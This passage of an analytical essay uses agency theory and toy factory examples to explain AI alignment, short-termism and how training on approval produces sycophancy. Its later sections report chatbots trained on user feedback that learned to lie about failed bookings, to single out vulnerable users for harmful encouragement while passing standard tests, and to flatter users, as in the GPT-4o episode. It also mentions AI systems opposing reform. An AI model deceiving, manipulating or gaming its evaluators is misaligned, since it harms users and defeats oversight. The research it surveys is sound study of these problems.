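In Bruno's factory, this year's stoppages are measured and have a weight of 1 for both Bruno and the evaluation. Next year's are unmeasured, so the system gives them a weight of 0.9(1 − λ) instead of 0.9. It makes repairs if 1 + 3.6(1 − λ) > 3, which holds as long as λ is below about 0.44. So an imperfectly faithful system could still give Bruno what he wants, because he faces a simple choice between two kinds of work. But in Wang and Huang's model the system can shift its effort gradually, and any gap above zero leaves the principal worse off.

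They concluded that every optimised AI agent will neglect what its evaluators don't measure, whatever alignment method its developers use. But their proof assumes that λ is above zero, meaning the system is not fully faithful. If λ is zero, the system's weights match the principal's and the distortion disappears. The theorem doesn't establish how close to zero training can bring λ.

Wang and Huang also called better evaluation and a smaller alignment gap complements, meaning that progress on one makes the other more valuable. Their inequality implies that it makes the other less valuable, since a given gap does the most harm when evaluators measure least. Either remedy would be enough for Bruno, because a fully faithful system would serve him well even if nobody measured next year's stoppages, and an evaluation that measured them properly would make even an unfaithful system do repairs. In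 practice the two do support each other, for a reason the model leaves out: Bruno can't know which system is faithful without some way of checking.

Verification may get harder as AI systems use more tools, because each new tool can interact with all the others. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Wang and Huang showed that unless spending on evaluation grows about as fast as the number of pairs, the share of quality dimensions that evaluation covers falls towards zero. This overstates the difficulty when one outcome sums up what the principal cares about. Bruno does not need to inspect every interaction between tools if he can learn in time how many stoppages each vendor's work prevents over two years.

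### The dispute over agency theory

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used this branch of economics to argue against Christiano's scenario. "Agency rents" are the extra income agents earn because principals can't see everything the agents know and do. Hanson thought it plausible that these rents and the losses from delegation grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If better AI made Bruno's crew twice as productive, Bruno would lose 3.2 an hour instead of 1.6, but he would gain 6 instead of 3, so he would be better off. Hanson took Christiano to be predicting that the losses would outgrow the gains until people were much worse off than before.

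Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on agency problems that supported this. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses they predict are modest. He suspected that a twelve-year-old king or queen, for example, would do better with cleverer advisers. He argued that anyone who thinks AI is different must show why. The record so far gives him some support, since *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the many known cases of agents exploiting flawed reward functions as typically harmless.

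Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents, and he said it did not. He expected AI to make people richer in absolute terms unless there was conflict, much as a rising China makes Americans richer. But people would lose their share of influence over the future. On this view, ordinary rents let AI systems gain wealth and influence, and most of the harm comes later, from how the systems use both. Models that measure only the loss on the delegated task leave out that harm.

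Carlier and Davidson also doubted that the models fit AI. Most of the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, but people often worry that AI will do something nobody thought of. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Results depend heavily on each model's details, so findings about human employees may not carry over to AI.

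Hanson answered that critics can make this complaint about any theory, and that those who expect AI to be different should build models that show it. He said some models did combine a less rational principal with a perfectly rational agent and found no huge rents. When a commenter asked for examples, Hanson linked three papers, but the commenter reported that none of them had this feature. Wang and Huang have since sketched a model of the kind Hanson asked for, in which a capable enough agent starts to undermine its own evaluation, so a smarter agent can leave the principal worse off. They present this result as a conjecture.

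Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered Hanson's example of the child ruler with an extreme failure of delegation. Richard III, protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Armstrong thought Hanson's argument worked only where institutions are strong enough to punish betrayal. Hanson replied that a few cases don't show that cleverer agents are worse on average. Comparing how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult rulers would provide better evidence.

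Carlier and Davidson report a broader doubt raised by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Since the industrial revolution, people seem to have used more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This is good evidence that proxies don't generally make people poorer. It is weaker evidence that they don't reduce people's influence over the future, which could shrink while people grow richer.

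None of this shows how much drift comes from principals like Anna. Agency theory measures losses against what the principal wants, so by that standard Anna loses nothing even if many machines fail next year. Hanson could therefore be right that agency losses are modest even if principals' own preferences cause a lot of drift.

### What could make the drift permanent

Clarke described five mechanisms that could lock in the drift, so that people could no longer correct it. Two of them, short-term incentives and regulatory capture, come mainly from principals' preferences. Regulatory capture happens when influential people who benefit from the pursuit of proxies block attempts to limit it. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, while regulators were trying to introduce new rules. A faithful AI system would help with the lobbying if its principal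 wanted it to.

The third mechanism, genuine ambiguity, arises mostly because people can't verify whether things are going well. Those who think all is well can point to excellent figures, while their critics have no equally concrete evidence. Clarke expected misinformation and online echo chambers to make agreement even harder. But better checking would not end every dispute, because some people would still disagree about what matters.

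Dependency is separate from the three sources. Clarke compared AI to electricity, which people would probably not give up even if research showed that it would make the distant future worse. If AI systems replaced most doctors and lawyers, many medical and law schools would close, and people would lose the skills needed to take the work back. The same could happen in Bruno's factory if his best mechanics left and an hour of repairs prevented only 1.5 hours of stoppages next year instead of 4. That hour would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, which is less than the 3 he gets from quick fixes. Bruno would now choose quick fixes even with perfect information and a faithful system, because past drift has made them the better choice.

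Clarke's last mechanism is opposition by the AI systems themselves, and one form of it requires them to have the wrong aims. A police system that has to minimise complaints by the end of the day might give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system might divide its opponents' attention or cut funding for research into better AI. The swap would remove this kind of resistance, but a faithful system could still fight reform on its principal's orders. In the other form, which is closer to ambiguity, the figures look so good that people see nothing to fix.

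Rohin Shah wrote in reply to Clarke that he expected lock-in mainly because of dependency and opposition. If he is right, whether the drift becomes permanent could depend largely on the aims of AI systems, even if principals start most of it.

Clarke's historical examples show both possibilities. Fossil fuel companies, their lobbyists and early scientific uncertainty delayed action on climate change, and misaligned AI played no part. The colonisation of New Zealand is closer to the case of agents with different aims. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools, partly because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. The tribes that traded were better off at first, but once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war.

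### LaCroix's three axes

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) also drew on agency theory to divide misalignment into three parts. The "objectives axis" concerns how well a system's formal objective captures the principal's real goals. The "information axis" concerns how well people can observe, understand and verify what the system does. The "principals axis" concerns whose interests the system serves, since developers, users and the people it affects may want different things.

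Bruno's problem lies on the information axis. LaCroix would count it as misalignment if nobody could monitor the system effectively, even if its objective were exactly right. On the definitions used here, a faithful system that nobody can check is still faithful, and the harm comes when Bruno replaces it with another. Carla's problem is harder to place because she already knows what her system is doing wrong, so more information would not help her. LaCroix's account would still group her problem with Bruno's. It holds that AI systems have no values of their own, only objectives that people give them, and it puts cases where a system learns something other than its official objective on the information axis.

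Anna fits LaCroix's scheme only if other people bear the consequences of her choices. If she bears them herself, the only conflict is with her later self, and none of the axes deals with that directly. If the next manager or the workers bear them, the principals axis shows this but w does not. A w of 0.4 may mean that Anna is impatient about her own future, or that other people will have to deal with next year's stoppages.

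LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance, to be managed by institutions that decide which goals AI systems may pursue, who can inspect them and whose interests count. This is convincing where Anna leaves others to bear the harm, and institutions that publish reliable results could help Bruno. It is much less convincing for Carla, who wants the right thing and can check whether she gets it. She mainly needs an engineer who can change the goal her system pursues.

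## How short-sighted users, managers and officials are

A principal like Anna, who cares much less about next year than about this year, gets quick fixes even from a perfectly faithful AI system. Economists and political scientists have looked for such people by questioning managers, comparing companies, matching election results with government spending and running experiments on phone use. Most of their findings about managers and voters concern decisions people made without AI, so misaligned AI cannot explain them.

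A person may choose a quick result because they care less about what happens later, because someone else rewards or punishes them for short-term results, or because they don't know what harm the choice will do later. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

### What finance chiefs would give up

Companies listed on US stock markets report their earnings every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts beforehand. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20 about what they do to meet such targets. If earnings looked likely to fall short near the end of a quarter, 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent would delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value.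 To keep earnings smooth from one period to the next, 78 per cent would give up some of the company's value: 52 per cent a small amount, 24 per cent a moderate amount and 2 per cent a large amount.

One question separated the effect of the earnings target from other reasons for rejecting a project. The executives imagined a company whose investors require a 12 per cent return. A project with the same risk as the rest of the business offers 16 per cent, so it is worth doing, but it would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share. The executives estimated how likely their company would be to go ahead with the project.

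| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row. In the first row, the company can do it and still match the forecast. In the second, the project causes a miss, and the probability of it going ahead drops by 21 percentage points. That drop measures the forecast's influence better than the 41 per cent chance of rejection in the second row does, because the executives put the chance of rejection at 20 per cent even when the company would still match the forecast.

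The executives' reasons had little to do with impatience. When asked why their company tried to avoid missing its earnings target, 81 per cent agreed that a miss creates uncertainty about the company's prospects, and 60 per cent agreed that outsiders might suspect hidden problems. Investors assume that any healthy company can find an extra cent or two, so they treat one that can't as if it were in serious trouble. More than three-quarters of the executives also thought that managers' concern for their own reputation helped explain the behaviour. One told the interviewers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Most believed that sacrificing some value was the lesser evil, and Graham and colleagues accepted that this might be their best choice, given how harshly markets react.

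So the survey mainly shows executives responding to an incentive that other people impose. They are less like Anna than like the honest vendor in Bruno's factory, who would lose the contract by making lasting repairs. The incentive arises because investors cannot verify whether a company with disappointing earnings is investing wisely or failing. Publishing the figures less often might not help. CFA Institute (2025), which represents investment professionals, argued that doing so would make market information less reliable without improving long-term decisions.

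Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part in the survey, and what people say they would do in an imagined case may differ from what they do. Graham and colleagues thought their figures might be too low, because executives have little reason to admit to destroying value. The survey also took place soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when adjusting the books had become risky. Only 8 per cent of respondents said they would change their accounting assumptions to reach a target, and some may have turned to cutting real spending because it was safer.

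### What companies do near the target

Company accounts are consistent with the executives' answers. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, combined analysts' forecasts with the accounts of about 1,500 US listed firms between 1990 and 2018. Far more firms finished just above the forecast than just below it. At firms that narrowly met the forecast, spending on research and development (R&D) grew 4.4 percentage points less than at firms that narrowly missed it, and patents grew more slowly over the next four years.

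Chief executives and finance chiefs at firms that just met the forecast, however, earned 3.6 per cent more in total than those at firms that just missed. They were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave within a year, against an average of 12.3 per cent. Terry warned against reading these gaps as effects of meeting a target, because firms partly control whether they meet it. But firms that cut research to reach a target would produce this pattern, and the pay and job losses give managers a good reason to do it.

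A company can raise its earnings per share without earning any more by buying back its own shares. If it makes $100 million and has 100 million shares, it earns $1.00 a share. If it buys back 2 million of them, the same profit comes to about $1.02 a share. The buyback has to be funded, and earlier research found that firms under pressure to do this cut investment and jobs. In *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues (2026) used census data on individual plants and found that the incentive also lowers productivity, both at the plants and across the firm. They attributed the loss to less investment in productivity-raising technology and to poor allocation of resources among a firm's plants. According to SMU's *The Cost of Being Short Term* (2026), an account of the research from Ersahin's university, cuts to technology, machines and skilled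 jobs can reduce efficiency for years.

Short-term financial pressure may also change the kind of research firms do. Shi, Sampson and colleagues (2025) studied influential innovations at US listed companies in *The Changing Nature of Firm Innovation*. A summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS's *Are Quarterly Earnings Pressures Hurting Companies’ Long-Term Innovation Prospects?* (2026), reports that firms under more of this pressure tended to produce fewer breakthroughs. If so, a firm's research budget could stay the same while its research becomes safer and less original, which would make the budget a poor measure of innovation.

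### Listed and private companies

If the stock market makes managers short-sighted, private firms should invest more than similar listed ones. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared the two groups in the US, using more than 400,000 yearly records of private firms from 2001 to 2011. The private firms invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to changes in investment opportunities.

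Private firms differ from listed ones in many ways, so Asker and colleagues looked for a pattern that only short-termism would predict. Share prices react sharply to earnings news at some companies and hardly at all at others. Where prices did not react, listed firms responded to new opportunities just as private firms did. The more prices reacted, the less listed firms responded to those opportunities, while private firms' behaviour stayed the same. This is strong evidence that an incentive causes the gap, because if listed companies simply attracted impatient managers, there would be no obvious reason for it to vanish where share prices don't react to earnings.

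Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment differences between public and private firms*, found the opposite using tax returns from a representative sample of all US corporations. Listed and private firms invested about equally in physical capital, but listed firms spent roughly 50 per cent more on R&D, relative to their assets, than similar private ones. This is hard to reconcile with severe short-termism. As Terry explained, US accounting rules subtract research spending from profits immediately but spread the cost of a machine over years, so a manager trying to raise this quarter's earnings would be expected to cut research first.

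Research-minded companies may be the ones that go public, so *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the same group, examined firms that joined or left the stock market. These firms devoted a larger share of their investment to R&D after listing and a smaller share after leaving. Comparing each firm with itself removes lasting differences between firms, but a company may still list when it is about to expand its research.

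Private and listed firms are easier to compare in the natural gas industry, because drilling projects resemble one another much more than whole companies do. Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, studied 74,670 projects and found that private firms responded less to new opportunities than listed firms did. When a promising project needed a lot of capital, private firms tended to sell it to a listed company. Gilje and Taillard concluded that access to outside money was an important reason for the difference. A stock market listing can therefore increase long-term investment even if it shortens managers' horizons, because it also gives firms access to the money they need to invest.

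### The case that corporate short-termism is overstated

Mark Roe, a professor at Harvard Law School, has argued that stock market short-termism is too small or too uncertain a problem to justify major reform. Roe (2022), in *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism*, found that the expected signs of severe damage to the US economy were missing. Capital spending fell faster in Europe and Japan, where companies depend less on stock markets, than in the United States. US companies' cash holdings were near record highs as a share of their assets despite buybacks, and their R&D had grown faster than the economy since the 1970s.

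Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, also thinks critics exaggerate. He argues that markets would not put high values on companies whose profits lie far in the future if investors cared only about the next quarter. This is a good argument that investors are not generally impatient, but it is weaker evidence that managers are free of pressure, since a highly valued company's share price can fall a long way. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, technology firms were less willing than others to take on the good project if it meant missing the forecast. The average probability that they would do so was 51 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for other firms.

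Investors may punish short-sighted cuts when they notice them. Tong and Zhang, in *Do capital markets punish managerial myopia?*, found that markets penalise companies that cut research to meet short-term earnings goals, especially companies with sophisticated investors. Earlier results were mixed. Terry, for instance, found that shares of firms that just met their forecast did better around the announcement than shares of firms that just missed. Both findings can be true if most investors see the earnings at once but only some see what the company gave up to reach them. In that case, much of the pressure on managers comes from investors' ignorance rather than their preferences.

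Roe's *Stock Market Short-Termism* (2022) reviewed the empirical research and found no consensus. Roe also doubts that studies of particular groups of firms reveal much about the whole economy. A company under pressure may drop a project that another company then takes up, as happened with the gas wells, so the economy loses less than the first company does.

Terry tried to allow for such effects with a model of the whole economy, and estimated that short-term pressure slows US growth by 0.05 percentage points a year. After five years, that would leave output about 0.25 per cent lower. This difference is too small to see in the trends Roe examined, and Roe acknowledged that investment and research might have been higher still without the pressure. The two findings are therefore compatible if short-termism is real but modest. The harm is still not trivial, because Terry put the loss of welfare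 at about 1 per cent, which is comparable to some estimates of the loss from recessions and booms.

In Terry's model, nobody is impatient. Managers want more research than is good for the owners, because research enlarges the part of the business they control. The board therefore knowingly chooses to penalise them for missing analysts' profit forecasts, which holds research spending down and raises the firm's value by about 1 per cent. But other companies learn from a firm's research without paying for it, so when every board does this, society gets too little research, and most of the harm falls on people outside the firm.

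This conclusion assumes that managers would otherwise overspend on research. If they would not, the pressure hurts owners too. Almeida and colleagues found lower productivity inside firms, which is some reason to think the pressure sometimes does hurt owners. It is still unclear whether boards are disciplining managers sensibly or misjudging the harm, and the answer affects whether better information would lead boards to stop.

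In *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Roe argued that pollution, mistreated workers and climate change come mostly from firms' ability to make others bear the harm, not from the short time horizons that people often blame. A company that leaks poison into the groundwater for decades may be planning carefully for the long run, and more patient shareholders wouldn't make it stop.

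Roe's point narrows what counts as short-termism. A factory that poisons its neighbours today is not neglecting later results. But if it saves money now by leaving the next generation to clean up, it is short-termist in the sense used here, because the people affected would not accept it. Roe would still say the problem is who bears the cost, not when. That view is usually right for choosing a remedy, because giving the owner a longer horizon helps only if the owner will eventually bear the cost.

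### Voters and the officials they elect

Politicians have a target too, which is to win the next election. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined US data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though it estimated that each $1 spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. It concluded that voters' behaviour distorts officials' incentives, so the government spends too little on preparation.

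A rough calculation shows how impatient voters would have to be for impatience alone to explain this. Suppose $1 of relief is worth $1 to them today, and let w be the weight they give to each dollar of future damage avoided. They should favour preparation if

15w > 1, which means w > 0.07

Even if relief were worth three times its cost because it reaches people who have lost their homes, voters who gave the future a weight above 0.2 would still favor preparation. Anna, who chose quick fixes, had a weight of 0.4. Some voters may care that little about the future, but more likely many don't know how much preparation achieves. They see relief arrive after a disaster, but have no flood to remember when a levee holds.

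Later research supports this explanation. Bechtel and Mannino found that people with medium or high exposure to disasters were no more willing to pay for preparation than people with little exposure. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reported that they attributed opposition to a lack of information, or to misconceptions about the advantages of preparation over relief. People who live through a hurricane evidently see what relief does for them without learning what a stronger building code would have done.

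Voters may also be less short-sighted than Healy and Malhotra's results imply. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports a 2022 finding by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor that voters care equally about both. Legislators typically believe that the public cares more about relief. If they are wrong, some of them neglect preparation to please voters who would have supported it.

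The two findings about voters can both be true. People can want preparation and still fail to reward it, because voting for a president is a crude way to express a view on flood defences, and few voters know what the government spent on them, which is another verification limit. The presidents Healy and Malhotra studied respond correctly to what wins votes, so they will change course only if voters start to notice preparation. But the legislators Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor studied misjudge what voters want, and an accurate poll might be enough to change their minds.

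These results show little about how patient the officials themselves are. A president who cares only about re-election has reason to favour relief, but so does one who cares deeply about floods in twenty years' time, since that president must stay in office to do anything about them. The official who hides the long hospital cases until after polling day could likewise be patient or short-sighted. Disaster spending may also be an extreme case, because its benefits depend on an event that may not happen during an official's term, whereas voters can judge a new bus service much sooner.

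### Users and their phones

The best evidence on users concerns social media. Many people say they spend more time on it than they would like, but this alone proves little, since people often say they would like to use their time differently and then don't. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) concluded in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on their field experiment, that addiction drives about one-third of social media use. Their original paper gave the figure as 31 per cent.

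The experiment let people set limits on their own future screen time. People who expect to give in to temptation may want such a limit, but it is useless to those who expect to agree with their later choices, because it can only stop them from doing what they will want to do. Allcott and colleagues reported that the limits substantially reduced use. This is much better evidence of a self-control problem than a complaint in a questionnaire. They also found that people pay too little attention to how today's use forms tomorrow's habits, and are only partly aware of their lack of self-control. Using an economic model based on these findings, they estimated that people would use social media about 31 percent less on average without the self-control problem.

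This is the clearest case so far of a real preference for the near term, but users themselves try to overrule it, whereas Anna would stand by her quick fixes. A user who sets a limit on Sunday and resents it on Monday evening has two conflicting preferences, and a system that serves what users want now could follow either, depending on when it asks them. Part of the problem is that some people don't foresee the habit. Telling them about it may help them decide to set a limit, but someone who already knows needs a limit that still holds on Monday evening. Allcott and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider measures that help people act on their own long-run preferences.

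The estimate also implies that self-control problems do not cause about two-thirds of social media use. People rank social media and smartphones among the activities where they have the most trouble controlling themselves, so the share caused by self-control problems is probably below one-third for most other things they do with software. There is no reason to expect a person who asks an AI system to check a contract or plan a journey to be nearly as impulsive as a person using social media.

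It is also unclear how much of the 31 per cent to blame on users. Social media companies choose what appears on the screen, and a feed built to keep people scrolling is harder to resist than a duller one. The experiment measured how users behave with existing products, so changing the feeds could lower the figure even if users stayed just as impatient.

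## How short-sighted approval becomes an AI system's own aim

Somebody chose the weekly score that taught Carla's AI system to make quick fixes. Perhaps an earlier manager cared little about next year, like Anna, or could not see next year's results, like Bruno. Either way, that manager's focus on the short term became the system's own aim, and remained so after Carla, who is patient and well informed, took over. Chatbots get many of their habits in a similar way, when developers train them on people's approval.

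### From a rating to an aim

A chatbot starts as a language model trained to predict text, and its developer then trains it to give answers people want. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely.

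In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers and choose one, or give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. A common method gives each answer a score r and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

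1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When a user asks a chatbot about opening a café, a reward model might give praise for the plan a score of 2 and a warning about the rent a score of 1. Those scores predict that people will choose the praise about 73 per cent of the time. The developer adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The chatbot then practises on new questions, and the reward model scores its answers.

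Long-term results are left out at the first step, because the user rates the answer before signing the lease. The data include the conversation and the rating but not the café's accounts two years later. A careful user can think about the lease when rating, but they must rely on beliefs that the chatbot has just influenced.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *RLHS*. A user's "foresight value" is the benefit they expect, given what they believe after the conversation. The "hindsight value" is the expected benefit given a picture of the world that the conversation has not influenced. Suppose a successful café is worth 10 to the user, a failed one is worth −10, and the true chance of success is 30 per cent. Opening it is then worth −4 on average. If praise convinces the user that the chance is 80 per cent, the plan seems worth 6. A warning that leads the user to drop the plan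 is worth 0. The user therefore rates the praise higher, although it leaves them worse off on average.

This user may care about the future as much as anyone. Like Bruno, they would reward lasting results if they could see them in time.

### Whose approval counts

Paid raters follow written guidelines, so a developer can tell them to check facts and mark down flattery. But they don't bear the consequences of the advice they rate, and they may not share users' priorities. The Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to learn from users directly.

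Users' ratings are free for the developer. But users often can't see what a chatbot did behind the scenes, and they may approve of an answer whose harm appears much later. They are also easier to target than paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. But it may have a great deal of information about the user it is talking to.

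Developers also track figures of their own, such as revenue and the share of users who come back. These can shape a chatbot even if they never enter its training, because a developer can build several versions, test them on samples of users and release the one with the best figures. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent in the product, but says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A return visit is at least a later signal than a thumbs-up, but people also return out of habit or loneliness.

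At Meta, the company's retention figure helped determine which user ratings counted. Han and colleagues chose to train on heart reactions, which they call "Love Reactions", partly because these correlated with retention. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 per cent higher.

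### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

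The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since it can favour agreeable answers. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

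Several checks missed the problem. The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers who talked with it before release thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the test results over these impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

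Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said users in A/B tests had preferred a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI later released, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that this version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. After the release, OpenAI's investigators concluded that the company had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

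The update seems to have strengthened a tendency GPT-4o already had. Altman said the last couple of updates had made it too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. This method produced a large rise in daily users, and engineers kept relying on it although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

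All three kinds of approval played a part. The primary reward signal, whatever its exact source, restrained the flattery, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably increased it, and the company's figures helped get the flattering version chosen. OpenAI has not published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the users' ratings alone contributed.

### What training on approval produces

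Williams and colleagues studied this process in a controlled experiment. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one group of conversations, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, they asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error.

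Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the first group and to tell the second that their bookings had gone through. The first group resembles Anna, because they approved of what they wanted at that moment. The second group resembles Bruno, because they wanted a ticket but approved of a lie because they couldn't check it.

The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded it. It recognised those users from clues about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, and a developer who looked only at average behaviour would have found nothing wrong.

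Williams and colleagues expected safeguards to work better than they did. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When another model was used to discard harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Christiano had warned that automated repairs to a proxy could go wrong in this way.

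Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, and Williams and colleagues conceded that some of their scenarios were unrealistic. Han and colleagues later tested a similar method on real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a heart, and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. Compared with the original chatbot, a version that gave this score a small weight received 9.7 per cent more hearts, and one that gave it three times that weight received 28 per cent more.

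The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its helpfulness scores fell more as the weight on hearts increased, and its safety scores fell in both versions. Under stronger optimization for hearts, it began adding endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often use a heart to close a conversation. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people rarely send hearts to a chatbot that turns them down.

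These effects are much milder than those in the simulations. Han and colleagues thought that careful weighting could control them, and the version with the smaller weight lost little helpfulness. But hearts are a poor way to detect the worst outcomes, because only about one message in a thousand receives one and a person can send a heart to advice that later turns out badly.

### Rating after the consequences

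Ratings that mislead because they come too early could be collected later, once the outcome is known. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes, because waiting for real ones would be slow and exposing people to bad advice to see what happens would be unethical. Their chatbot advised a shopper, played by a language model, on products whose features only the chatbot could see. The shopper then chose a product and rated the advice. In the standard version, it gave its rating straight after the conversation. In the hindsight version, it first learned, for example, whether the television it had bought had the 8K resolution it needed.

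The simulation does not have to be perfect. The chatbot's answer does not affect the simulated outcome of a given purchase, so the chatbot cannot improve its rating by making the product sound better than it is.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the resulting chatbots, half with each version. A shopper scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For any other purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

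| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked only for immediate ratings would see almost no difference between the chatbots and might choose the worse one, even though the company's customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

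Impatience can't explain this result, because the researchers told the shoppers what they needed and that requirement never changed. The shoppers couldn't check the chatbot's claims before rating it, and that alone was enough to produce a chatbot that misled people.

It is easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution, but much harder to predict what two years of daily reassurance will do to someone's friendships. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that longer chains of cause and effect will need other forms of simulation. Someone also has to decide how far ahead to simulate, as with the final time T in Kanwal and Tran's condition.

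### Alignment myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call the general problem alignment myopia, which they define as a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. They reviewed research on how long-term use of AI affects people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self, and found this tension in each area. For example, a chatbot that does a task for someone saves them effort now but may weaken their skill at it. In a year-long study they cite, cancer specialists became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise.

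A specialist who finishes work early has good reason to rate the system highly. This is good evidence that ratings miss slow harm, but not that training on ratings causes it, since people could lose skills they stop using even if the system were candid and accurate. Denton and colleagues did not claim that current training methods were the only cause. They also noted that it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular chatbot behavior.

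They warned against using retention as a measure of long-term benefit. The designers of recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, first pursued clicks and views, then realised that these differ from what users want in the long run. Many switched to long-term retention, but it often fails to capture addiction and weakened relationships, and pursuing it can make them worse. A later measurement can therefore be as poor a proxy for long-term benefit as an early one.

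Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to offer at least one chatbot mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think along with them or challenge them. They could always overrule it. Days or weeks later, the developer could ask volunteers whether they regretted a decision or had moved closer to a goal.

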